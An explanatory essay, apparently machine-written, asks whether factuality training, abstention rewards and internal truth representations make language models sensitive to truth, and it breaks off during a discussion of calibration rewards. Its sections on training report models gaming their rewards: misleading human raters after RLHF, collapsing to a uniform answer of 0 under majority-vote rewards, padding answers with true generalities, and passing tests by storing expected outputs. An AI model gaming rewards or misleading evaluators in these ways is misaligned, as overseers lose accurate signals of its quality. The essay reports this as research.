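# Whether factuality training and internal truth representations make language models truth-sensitive

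## The charge that language models are indifferent to truth, and the objection to it

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are chatbots that run on such models. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, critics have charged that these programs are indifferent to truth, meaning that whether a statement is true makes no difference to whether the program produces it. One objection is that developers now train models to be accurate, to express uncertainty and to decline to answer when they lack the information, and that researchers have found internal states that differ between true and false statements. According to this objection, such a model has a working concern for truth even if it feels and intends nothing.

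### How a language model comes to answer questions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text "The capital of Spain is", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, with most of the probability on "Madrid". The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. The model computes the probabilities through many layers of arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Researchers call these numbers the model's internal activity. If a model represents anything about truth while it answers, researchers would look for it in these numbers.

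Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers run the model over a huge corpus, much of it from the internet. The model predicts each next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal settings to make the token that actually follows more probable. Nobody marks the sentences as true or false. If a document falsely claims that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the correct prediction is still "Moon". Truth does affect pretraining, since people get the capital of Spain right far more often than they get it wrong, but only by making some continuations more likely than others.

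A model fresh from pretraining continues text, and it may well continue a question with another question. Post-training covers everything developers do afterwards to shape how the model answers. They train it on example conversations, or they reward it automatically, for example when a program checks the answer to a sum. They also use human preferences, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The language model receives only a score, and whether a higher score goes with a truer answer depends on what the raters preferred and how much they could check.

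Developers name honesty among their aims. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), which argues that chatbot outputs have meanings and can be true or false, quotes AI researchers who wrote in 2022 that they wanted models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers explained honesty as not fabricating information or misleading the user. Measuring success at that requires treating the outputs as true or false. But the fact that developers want a model to be honest does not show that the trained model is.

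### Bullshit, from Frankfurt to ChatGPT

The critics take their vocabulary from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose essay *On Bullshit* (2005, first published in 1986) asks how bullshit differs from lying. In his central example, Fania Pascal, who had just had her tonsils out, told her friend Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein replied in disgust that she did not know what such a dog feels like. Pascal did feel bad, so she was not lying, and she had not made a careless mistake either. Wittgenstein apparently thought she had offered a description without trying to get it right. Frankfurt takes this "indifference to how things really are" to be the essence of bullshit.

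On this account, a liar has to keep track of what he takes to be the truth, because he must build his falsehood around it. Frankfurt's example of a bullshitter is a Fourth of July orator who talks about the Founding Fathers so that the crowd will think him a patriot. Most people treat the falsity of a statement as a reason, perhaps a weak one, not to make it, but the bullshitter doesn't treat it as a reason for or against.

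Bullshit therefore need not be false. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy and is still defective because of how it was made. So a long record of correct answers does not clear a speaker of the charge. Frankfurt also allows that the bullshitter pays attention to the facts when they affect whether he can get away with what he says. A speaker who checks a figure only because a journalist in the room would catch a mistake may still be bullshitting, even though his answer now depends on the true figure. Anyone who defends language models by showing that their answers depend on the facts has to address this case.

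Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, applied the idea to chatbots in *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024). They objected to calling a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations" because the word implies that the system normally perceives the world and has misperceived it this time. In their view, the same process produces both true and false outputs, and that process does not aim at truth.

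They count any utterance as bullshit if its speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is hard bullshit if it is also intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, and soft bullshit if it is not. Humphries, in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, a short recorded explanation, illustrates hard bullshit with a politician who praises a great country. The politician does not care whether the country is great but wants his listeners to believe that he cares about it. Frankfurt's text supports both the hard and soft readings of bullshit. Wyatt, in the talk *Output first*, says that Frankfurt's official account requires both indifference to whether the statement is true and an intention to hide that indifference. But Pascal, Frankfurt's own example, hid nothing, so her case fits the soft reading.

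Hicks and his co-authors argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it has no intention to convey truths and so is indifferent to them. If it does have intentions, the best guide to them is its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing, human-like text. True sentences may often be likelier than false ones, which would make ChatGPT more accurate than chance, but a good human bullshitter is also more accurate than chance.

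The case for hard bullshit is more tentative. The three authors argue from ChatGPT's function, which is to imitate human speech and so to pass for a speaker with beliefs and an agenda. They compare the process that produced it to artificial selection, and they point out that many philosophers of mind trace the goals of animals and people to some kind of selection. If ChatGPT has anything like an intention, it is to seem like someone talking. Humphries adds that a truly intelligent system would look worse, since it really would intend to deceive, though he does not expect that to happen.

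The argument that a program has no intentions does not show that its outputs are independent of the truth. A thermometer has no intentions, and in that thin sense it is indifferent to the temperature, but its reading changes when the temperature does. The argument about design is stronger, but it relies on a description of training that stops at pretraining. Hicks and his co-authors describe a program that learns to predict the next word and receives feedback on whether it predicted correctly. They discuss connecting a chatbot to a database or a search engine, and they mention, with some doubt, OpenAI's plans to train models in step-by-step reasoning. They say almost nothing about RLHF and the rest of post-training, though the ChatGPT that people used in 2024 had been through it.

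### The objection in four premises

The three authors' own comparison with artificial selection makes post-training relevant. If selecting for human-sounding text can give a program the function of sounding human, then selecting for correct answers might give it the function of answering correctly. Several philosophers have drawn this inference. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) reports Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn's view that the outputs of a merely pretrained model may function only to be statistically probable, while suitable further training may give a model the function of producing true or informative sentences. In *AI assertion* (2025), Butlin and Viebahn hold that pretrained models lack outputs with descriptive functions, and that models tuned for "groundedness" or "correctness" may have them.

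Set out in full, the objection has four premises:

1. Post-training selects for true answers and for admissions of ignorance.
2. Models have internal states that vary with the truth of statements.
3. Those states steer the answers that models give.
4. A system whose answers depend on the facts in this way is not indifferent to truth.

Each premise can fail while the others stand, and the sections below test them in turn.

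*How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, an essay written when GPT-4 and Claude 3 were current models, gave early support to the claim about post-training. It states that models are more truthful after being tuned for factuality, and suggests that this is because tuning gives more weight to the kinds of source that led to truthful answers during training. The essay offers no new experiments and presents its ideas as quick takes, some of them speculative. *The Polite Liar* (2025) takes the opposite view of post-training. It argues that human raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which encodes truth, so RLHF entrenches models' indifference to truth. This is too strong as a claim about all preference training, because a rater who marks an answer down for an error makes the reward depend partly on truth. There is some evidence for the underlying worry, however, as *Machine Bullshit*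 (2025) reports that RLHF is associated with more indifference to truth, measured on an index that the paper introduces.

It is easy to confuse evidence that a model contains information about truth with evidence that its answers use that information. An internal state can vary with truth without affecting the answer, just as a factory can have an accurate pressure gauge while its valve runs on a timer. To show that the state affects the answer, researchers have to change the state and see whether the answer changes.

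No experiment can settle the last premise, because it defines indifference. The speaker who checks his figures for fear of the journalist is a counterexample to it. Some philosophers support the objection. Fisher (2024) argues in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* that models can bullshit but need not, given appropriate guardrails. Wyatt reports that Gunkel and Coghlan think it misleading to call models wholly indifferent when tuning makes them appear to track truth.

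The objection does not depend on whether chatbots assert anything, which is itself disputed. Butlin and Viebahn require that others be able to sanction an asserter for what it says, and they conclude that even tuned models fail this test. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers an opposing argument from Freiman and Miller. They argue that if an airport announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it, it is hard to see why the same announcement from a computer should not be one, since it serves the same function and tells passengers the same thing. On either view, whether the announcement depends on when the plane leaves is a separate question.

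### Accuracy, sensitivity, concern and care

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing four things that a speaker or a system might have. An example about the weather shows how they differ.

A guess can be accurate. An article about trust in The Conversation imagines someone who guesses that it is raining, tells a friend so, and turns out to be right. The person would have said the same thing if the sky had been clear. High scores on a test of factual questions, by themselves, show only accuracy.

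A statement is truth-sensitive if it would have been different had the facts been different. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave exact conditions for this idea in his theory of knowledge. A lamp marked RAIN in an old house might have a faulty switch that turns it on whenever water comes through the roof and leaves it off on dry days. The lamp would then depend on the weather, but only by accident, because the wiring and the roof are bad.

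Unlike the lamp, a system has a functional concern for truth only if telling true from false is part of its purpose and the result guides its output. For example, engineers might test a weather station against measured rainfall and add a second detector to screen out dew and lawn-sprinkler spray before the display changes to "rain". The station has no feelings about rain, but its makers organised it around the difference between real rain and false signs of it, and they would count a wrong display as a malfunction.

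A person can also care about the truth. Suppose a woman tells her neighbour that the afternoon will stay dry, then hears rain an hour later. She hurries out to warn him before his washing is soaked, annoyed with herself for having been so sure. She would mind having been wrong even if he never found out. When Hicks, Humphries and Slater write that ChatGPT cannot care about the truth of its output, they mean this kind of caring, and few of their opponents would disagree. The objection requires only that a model's output be sensitive to the truth, as a weather station's readings are to the weather.

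## How models are trained to give accurate answers, and what the reward measures

Training can select only for what developers can score, and they have no way to measure whether an arbitrary sentence is true. They score something else, such as a person's approval, agreement with a web page or the model's own confidence. The objection's claim that post-training selects for true answers therefore holds only to the extent that these scores correlate with truth.

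### One round of factuality training

Factuality training is post-training that favours accurate answers. Much of it follows the procedure in Tian, Mitchell and colleagues' *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). A language model wrote ten short biographies of each of 355 well-known people, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the ten differed. A second model split each biography into atomic claims, statements that each contain one piece of information. A third model checked every claim against the person's Wikipedia article, and the fraction of supported claims became the biography's score. The researchers then paired biographies of the same person, labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trained the first model to make the preferred biography more probable.

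Suppose a prompt asks for a short biography of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, and the model produces two answers. The answers are invented, but their errors are typical.

| Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|
| Born in Paris: supported | Born in Paris: supported |
| Born in 1955: supported | Born in 1951: not supported |
| Plays the cello: supported | Plays the flute: not supported |
| Career began at age ten: not supported | Has won Grammy Awards: supported |
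| Score: 3/4 = 0.75 | Score: 2/4 = 0.50 |

Answer A wins. The update uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that turns each pair into a single number, the loss, which training tries to make smaller:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)$$

Here π(A) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole text of answer A, and π_ref(A) is the probability from a frozen copy made before this training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly a change in probability affects the loss. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the expression in brackets rises to 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63.

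The formula has no term for individual claims, so the update raises the probability of answer A as a whole, including its mistake about the age of ten, and lowers the probability of answer B, including the true statement about the Grammys. The scores only determine which answer is preferred, so a small difference in score counts as much as a large one. Training favours true claims because, over thousands of pairs, they appear more often in the preferred answers. Tian and colleagues reported that a model trained this way made 58% fewer factual errors in biographies, and 40% fewer in medical answers, than the ordinary chat version of a model of the same size.

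More recent methods often use online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers throughout training instead of learning from a fixed set of pairs. A program scores each answer, and the update compares that score with the average for the prompt. If four answers score 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, the average is 0.5, so the update makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely, and leaves the middle two alone.

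### What an answer can be scored against

In ordinary RLHF, a false answer that looks right to the rater gets the same reward as a true one, so a model can raise its score by becoming more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that approval rose after training but correctness did not necessarily rise, and that human evaluators accepted more wrong outputs as right than before. When the researchers trained with a better reward, correctness did improve, which suggests that the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) also observed that conventional alignment often led models to state more falsehoods. Replacing the human rater with a language model does not remove the problem. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Tong Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) corrected a factual error in an answer and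 found that a model acting as judge raised the answer's score by only 0.1.

Scoring against documents rewards agreement with those documents, so a falsehood that Wikipedia repeats earns credit, and a true statement that no retrieved page mentions can count as an error. The second effect is large. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reran five published training methods. When they checked the same biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of claims counted as correct fell by about twenty percentage points for the models that wrote at length.

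Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand and agreed on 78% of them. Where they agreed, the search-based scorer was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted, but only 65% of those it had rejected. A model that learns from such a score therefore gains little by inventing facts, but it also learns to avoid obscure truths.

Mathematics and programming allow a stricter check. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, and a test suite runs a program and compares its output with the expected output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)* calls training with these checks reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, and notes that an answer can still pass the check without being correct. A program that stores the expected outputs of its tests instead of computing them would pass every test.

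This is the closest a reward comes to measuring truth, but a proof checker can check few of the questions that people ask a chatbot, and the benefit may not spread to other subjects. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Xilun Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Search results supported 44.7% of the claims in its long answers, against 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without the reasoning training. The researchers suspect that this training concentrated on mathematics and coding and neglected factual accuracy. As a remedy, *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) proposes checking each sentence of the reasoning against evidence, as well as the final answer.

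A model's own confidence takes fewer resources to measure than any of these. In a second version of their method, Tian and colleagues did not use Wikipedia. They turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", had a model answer it twenty times, and used the share of answers that matched the most common one as the score. The method relies on a model's answers tending to agree more when they are right. But a model that trains on its own agreement can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

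The simplest such reward is a majority vote, which rewards an answer if it matches the most common one among the model's own samples. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth (2025)* proves that this drives the probability of the likeliest answer towards 1, whether or not it is true. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia 60% of the time and Canberra 40% of the time, the vote rewards Sydney until the model almost never answers Canberra.

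The vote can also settle on an answer unrelated to the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision? (2026)* gives an example from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, after 846 steps of training on science problems. One problem asked about a solution of sucrose in water and another about the maximum speed of a wheel. The model worked out the correct results, 68.4 grams and a formula for the speed, but training had taught it to give 0 as its final answer to both. It received the full reward because all its samples agreed on 0.

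Voting sometimes fails less badly. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision (2026)* reports that accuracy can improve at first, then collapse once the model has learned to exploit its own labels. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients (2026)* suggests that voting can stand in for real checking when the errors across a batch of problems have little in common. Such errors can cancel out, but a mistake that many problems share pushes the model in one direction.

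Developers can also score an answer with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property such as truth from the model's internal activity, and use that score as the reward. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, in *Features as Rewards*. One pair of probes found doubtful claims in the model's text. The model then had to maintain, retract or correct each claim, and another pair of probes scored its retractions and corrections. The probes had learned from labels that a larger model produced using web search, so the reward still depended on outside evidence. Using the probes cost about a hundredth as much as running the larger model each time.

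If the probe's scores diverged from the truth, the model might learn to produce whatever activity scores as a good correction. Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model during training. They found no sign of evasion, though they acknowledge that heavier training might produce it. Their main result, 58% fewer false claims, is for the model running with its probes, which keep catching errors while it writes. Without the probes, the trained model made about 10% fewer false claims than the original, with almost the same number of claims per answer.

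### What factuality rewards achieved in 2025 and 2026

The work of Xilun Chen and colleagues at Meta shows how much depends on the exact formula. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and scored its answers with VeriScore, a program that extracts checkable claims and compares them with web search results. For an answer with T claims, F of them supported, the reward was

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot [\text{better than the original model's answer}]$$

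The first term measures precision, the share of claims that are correct, and the second measures detail. The bracket equals 1 if a language model judges the new answer better than the original model's answer to the same question, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and quality, respectively.

Before training, evidence supported 45.0% of the model's claims across six sets of questions. Fine-tuning on the most accurate of ten sampled answers raised this to 55.9% but cut the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5. Adding DPO raised the supported share to 67.8% and restored the detail, but a separate judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time. Online reinforcement learning, with λ at zero and a small weight on quality, reached 68.1%, with 29.0 supported claims per answer. The judge preferred its answers to the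 original model's 54.4% of the time.

The researchers also removed the quality term and kept the other two. Precision rose to 74.5%, the highest of any version they tried, and supported claims rose to 38.3 per answer, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. The model had filled its answers with correct generalities. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many true facts about immigration law.

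Tong Chen and colleagues addressed the same problem with a different reward, which is 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. An answer with one error in forty claims gets 0, so padding it with true remarks cannot raise its reward. They compared this reward with four other ways of training the same model, Qwen3-8B. The error rate is the share of unsupported claims in long answers, and the last column is a score for general helpfulness.

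| Training | Error rate (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 54.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the most factual answers | 60.9 | 55.7 |
| DPO on factuality pairs | 53.4 | 53.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, overall-quality judge | 65.4 | 55.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, all-or-nothing reward | 37.5 | 53.9 |

Rewarding general quality made the model less accurate than no further training. The all-or-nothing reward did best, largely by removing falsehoods. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Even so, 45.8% of the trained model's claims in biographies lacked support. An answer with very little information can also earn this reward, because it contradicts nothing. When the researchers loosened the penalty that keeps the model close to its original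 behaviour, the model began to give very short, uninformative answers.

Rewarding coverage instead of precision has the opposite problem. *Eat Your Precision (2026)* examines rewards that count how many checklist items an answer covers, and points out that an answer can score well on these while containing a good deal of poor material. The paper combines coverage with a measure of how much of the answer is necessary and correct.

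These gains come from researchers testing their own methods. Amatya and colleagues independently rebuilt five methods, including FLAME and the one from Meta, and none reproduced in full. FLAME did make biographies more accurate, but its answers won 37.7% of helpfulness comparisons instead of the published 51.2%. The team then trained one 8-billion-parameter model with each method and scored the results in the same way. No method clearly beat the model without this training, apart from a small gain for the Meta method once irrelevant claims were filtered out, and an artefact in the score for FAITH. FAITH was designed around short answers, and it had the highest precision on biographies because it wrote about one sentence, with an average of 0.4 supported claims.

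That rerun does not refute the original results, because the researchers did much less training, with about a tenth of the published number of steps for the Meta method, and ran each method only once. They also did not test the all-or-nothing reward. But they found the same kind of padding that the Meta researchers had tried to prevent. Every method that answered at length included true but irrelevant claims in about two-fifths of its biographies, and the Meta reward rose with the number of such claims.

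### True examples that teach a model to fabricate

Training a model directly on true statements, without scoring its answers, can go wrong. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) showed why in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked a Google model a large set of factual questions, each many times with varied prompts, and classed a fact as unknown to the model if it never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on correct question-and-answer pairs, with a different proportion of unknown facts each time, and tested it on other questions.

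The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them its answers to other questions got worse. A simple equation fitted the results closely:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here k is the number of known facts that the model had learned to answer, divided by the total number of training examples, and u is the same ratio for unknown facts. Each unknown fact learned lowered accuracy about as much as each known one raised it. The clearest case is a model trained only on unknown facts, all of them true. On test questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly, it scored 95.6% when the researchers stopped training early and 55.8% when they let it learn every example.

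More recent experiments support this. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It (2026)*, accuracy on questions kept out of training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. It stayed level when the researchers left those facts out. Part of the harm comes from forgetting. *How do language models learn facts? (2025)* found that fine-tuning on new individuals quickly damaged what a model had learned about earlier ones. Another part seems to come from imitation. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs (2025)* cites work in which models answered unfamiliar questions by imitating the unfamiliar examples in their training. Training a model on facts it doesn't know also teaches it to answer confidently when it doesn't know the answer.

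Reinforcement learning avoids some of this because the model trains on its own answers. It mostly changes how often the model gives answers that it could already give. *Beyond Reasoning (2026)* found that training on factual questions raised the probability of correct answers that the model had previously produced only rarely. Rewarding a correct answer that appears once in fifty attempts can make it more common, but an answer that never appears can't be rewarded. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning (2025)* accounts for this limit by scoring answers against a checklist of verified facts that the original model could already state.

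### A political lean from data about facts

A reward model can also learn more from truthfulness data than its developers intended. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models of three sizes to score correct statements above incorrect ones. They used four datasets, which covered facts from Wikipedia, school science, common misconceptions and obvious everyday truths. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pairing a left-leaning statement with a right-leaning one on the same topic. The left-leaning statements received the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and the gap usually grew with model size.

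Political material in the training data does not explain the result. It made up about 2% of one collection and under 1% of the others, and the researchers removed it before training. They also tested whether wording was responsible, as could happen if false statements and right-leaning ones both used more negations. A crude model based only on short runs of words showed a similar lean on the everyday truths but not on the other three collections. The lean was strongest on labour unions and reversed on taxation and the death penalty.

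Nobody has identified the cause. Some political statements make factual claims, so part of the lean could in principle reflect accuracy. But the reward models also scored statements about whether a state should execute murderers, which a school science collection cannot settle. They had learned some pattern that went with truth in their training data and applied it where it no longer measured truth. Fulay and colleagues did not train a language model against these scores, but a model trained that way would learn the lean along with the facts.

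### What the training selects for

All of this training selects for answers that pass a check. When the check compares answers with evidence, this is a form of selection for truth. If Yo-Yo Ma had been born in Lyon, the reference pages would have listed Lyon, and both answers in the example would have lost a point for giving Paris. Unlike pretraining, training with a search-based reward makes a common falsehood less probable when the sources don't support it. So the objection is right about accuracy on subjects that the sources cover.

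But the same rewards also select for short answers, safe generalities and well-documented subjects whenever those are easier ways to score well. A reward based on whether a model's answers agree with each other may not select for truth at all.

The check also runs only during training. In the method of Tian and colleagues, as in most of the others, the finished model generates text without a scorer. Its accuracy about a person who appeared in none of the training prompts therefore depends on what training changed inside it. A lower error rate cannot show whether the model now makes better use of information about what is true or has only learned to write the kinds of sentences that are rarely false.

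## How models are trained to state uncertainty and to decline to answer

Accuracy training cannot stop a model from making false statements about things it never learned. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. On three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. According to the objection, developers now train models to decline in such cases and to state how confident they are.

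### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a language model that has seen a person's birthday at most once can't work it out from other information. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays.

With no information about a birthday, the best prediction gives each date a probability of about 1 in 365. Those probabilities are well calibrated, but the program then prints one date with no sign of doubt, and it will be wrong 364 times in 365. The proof assumes error-free training text, so real models may do worse. It also builds on an earlier framework in which, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, a fact is a statement that the source documents might contain, so "wrong" there means absent from the documents.

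Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual scoring discourages it. Most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. Since "I don't know" scores zero, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for admitting ignorance.

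Developers choose between versions of a model partly by these scores, so the scores affect which versions people use. In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors, yet o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy.

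Giving a model a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn points when the search finds nothing useful. Frankfurt wrote that bullshit is unavoidable when circumstances require people to talk about what they do not know, and an exam that gives no credit for blank answers creates such circumstances.

### A penalty that makes declining worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The examiner picks a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect this score from answering:

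$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p(1-t) - (1-p)\,t}{1-t} = \frac{p - t}{1-t}$$

The result is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering scores better on average than declining only above the threshold. Take t = 0.75, which makes the penalty 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). At a confidence of 0.6, answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should decline. At 0.9, answering scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the model should answer. Ordinary grading is the case t = 0, in which a wrong answer loses no points.

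Stating the threshold matters because the right amount of caution varies. A wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry. If the question gives the threshold, a single model can do well at every level of caution by answering exactly when its chance of being right exceeds that threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and it doesn't require the model to report any number.

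In their 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues added such instructions to the SimpleQA questions and gave them to four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four responded to the stated penalty by declining more often as the threshold rose, but they still answered too often. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were correct, although the instructions favoured answering only when the chance of being correct was above 75%.

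The experiment also tested a simple correction in which each model answered every question twice, compared the answers, and declined if they disagreed. This improved every model's score at each of these penalties. The models' answers therefore contained information about their reliability that the models had not used when deciding whether to answer.

### Rewarding a model for declining

The same scoring can serve as a training reward. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, meaning that answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the probability of being correct is above 0.5.

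Training used online reinforcement learning, which compares each answer's score with the average for the question. If the model produces one false answer and one "I don't know", a right-or-wrong reward gives both the same score, so the model learns nothing from the pair. The three-valued reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a false answer. The average for the same pair is then −0.5, and the update makes declining more likely. If the model instead produces two correct answers and one "I don't know", the average is about 0.67, and the update makes declining less likely. In general, declining beats the average only if the model's answers to that question are wrong more often than right, so the reward encourages the model to decline the questions it tends to get wrong.

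Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The table gives percentages for test questions from the same set, which the model answered using retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" as the answer to some questions | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 |
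| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, three-valued reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

The right-or-wrong reward produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated "I don't know" responses, as the argument about guessing predicts. The three-valued reward produced slightly fewer correct answers and half as many wrong ones. A separate language model graded the answers against reference answers, and the results barely changed when the researchers replaced it with either of two other models.

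These figures alone don't show that the model declined the right questions. The results without retrieved documents are better evidence. Averaged over four sets of questions, the trained model's wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while its correct answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%, so almost all of the extra refusals replaced wrong answers. If the model had declined at random, its correct and wrong answers would have fallen by the same proportion.

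The third row of the table shows a cruder method called R-Tuning. The researchers asked the original model each training question 256 times. If it never answered correctly, they changed the reference answer to "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the model on the revised data. They tested this model and the one trained with the three-valued reward on school arithmetic, which neither had been trained on. The R-Tuning model declined 91.3% of the problems, including most of the 83.0% that the original model could solve. The model trained with the three-valued reward declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

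Models trained with a higher reward for declining decline more often. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, answering has the higher expected reward when the model's confidence is above 25%, 50% and 75% respectively. The trained models declined 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of the CRAG questions. Raising the reward from 0 to +0.5 reduced wrong answers by 3.6 percentage points and correct answers by 6.1. That trade is worthwhile only if wrong answers are bad enough to justify losing the correct ones.

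The reward fixes this trade-off during training, and a user can't change it later. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt to train models on confidence thresholds stated in the prompt didn't make them behave differently at different thresholds, and proposes a method meant to fix this. *I-CALM* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and puts the payoffs in the prompt, along with instructions to be humble and truthful.

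Rewards for declining also give the model no signal to try answering again when every answer in a group is "I don't know", because all of them score 0 and none differs from the average. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is about collapse in training that penalises errors.

### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

Declining is a yes-or-no choice, but a model can also answer and say how sure it is. To train a model to do this, developers need a reward that it cannot increase by overstating or understating its confidence. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

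The best-known example is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used. Let q be the stated confidence, and let the outcome be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is the squared difference between the two, and lower is better. If the true probability of being right is p, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on q. The term before it is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected score, which is the best one. If p is 0.6, reporting 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.24, reporting 0.9 gives 0.33 and reporting 1 gives 0.40.

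The score has to square the difference between confidence and outcome. If it used the absolute difference instead, a model with a 60% chance of being correct would receive an average penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 but only 0.40 for reporting 1. Training on that score would teach the model to claim certainty about any answer more likely than not to be correct.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built the Brier score into a training method that they call RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence. Its reward is 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the Brier score:

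$$R = \text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2$$

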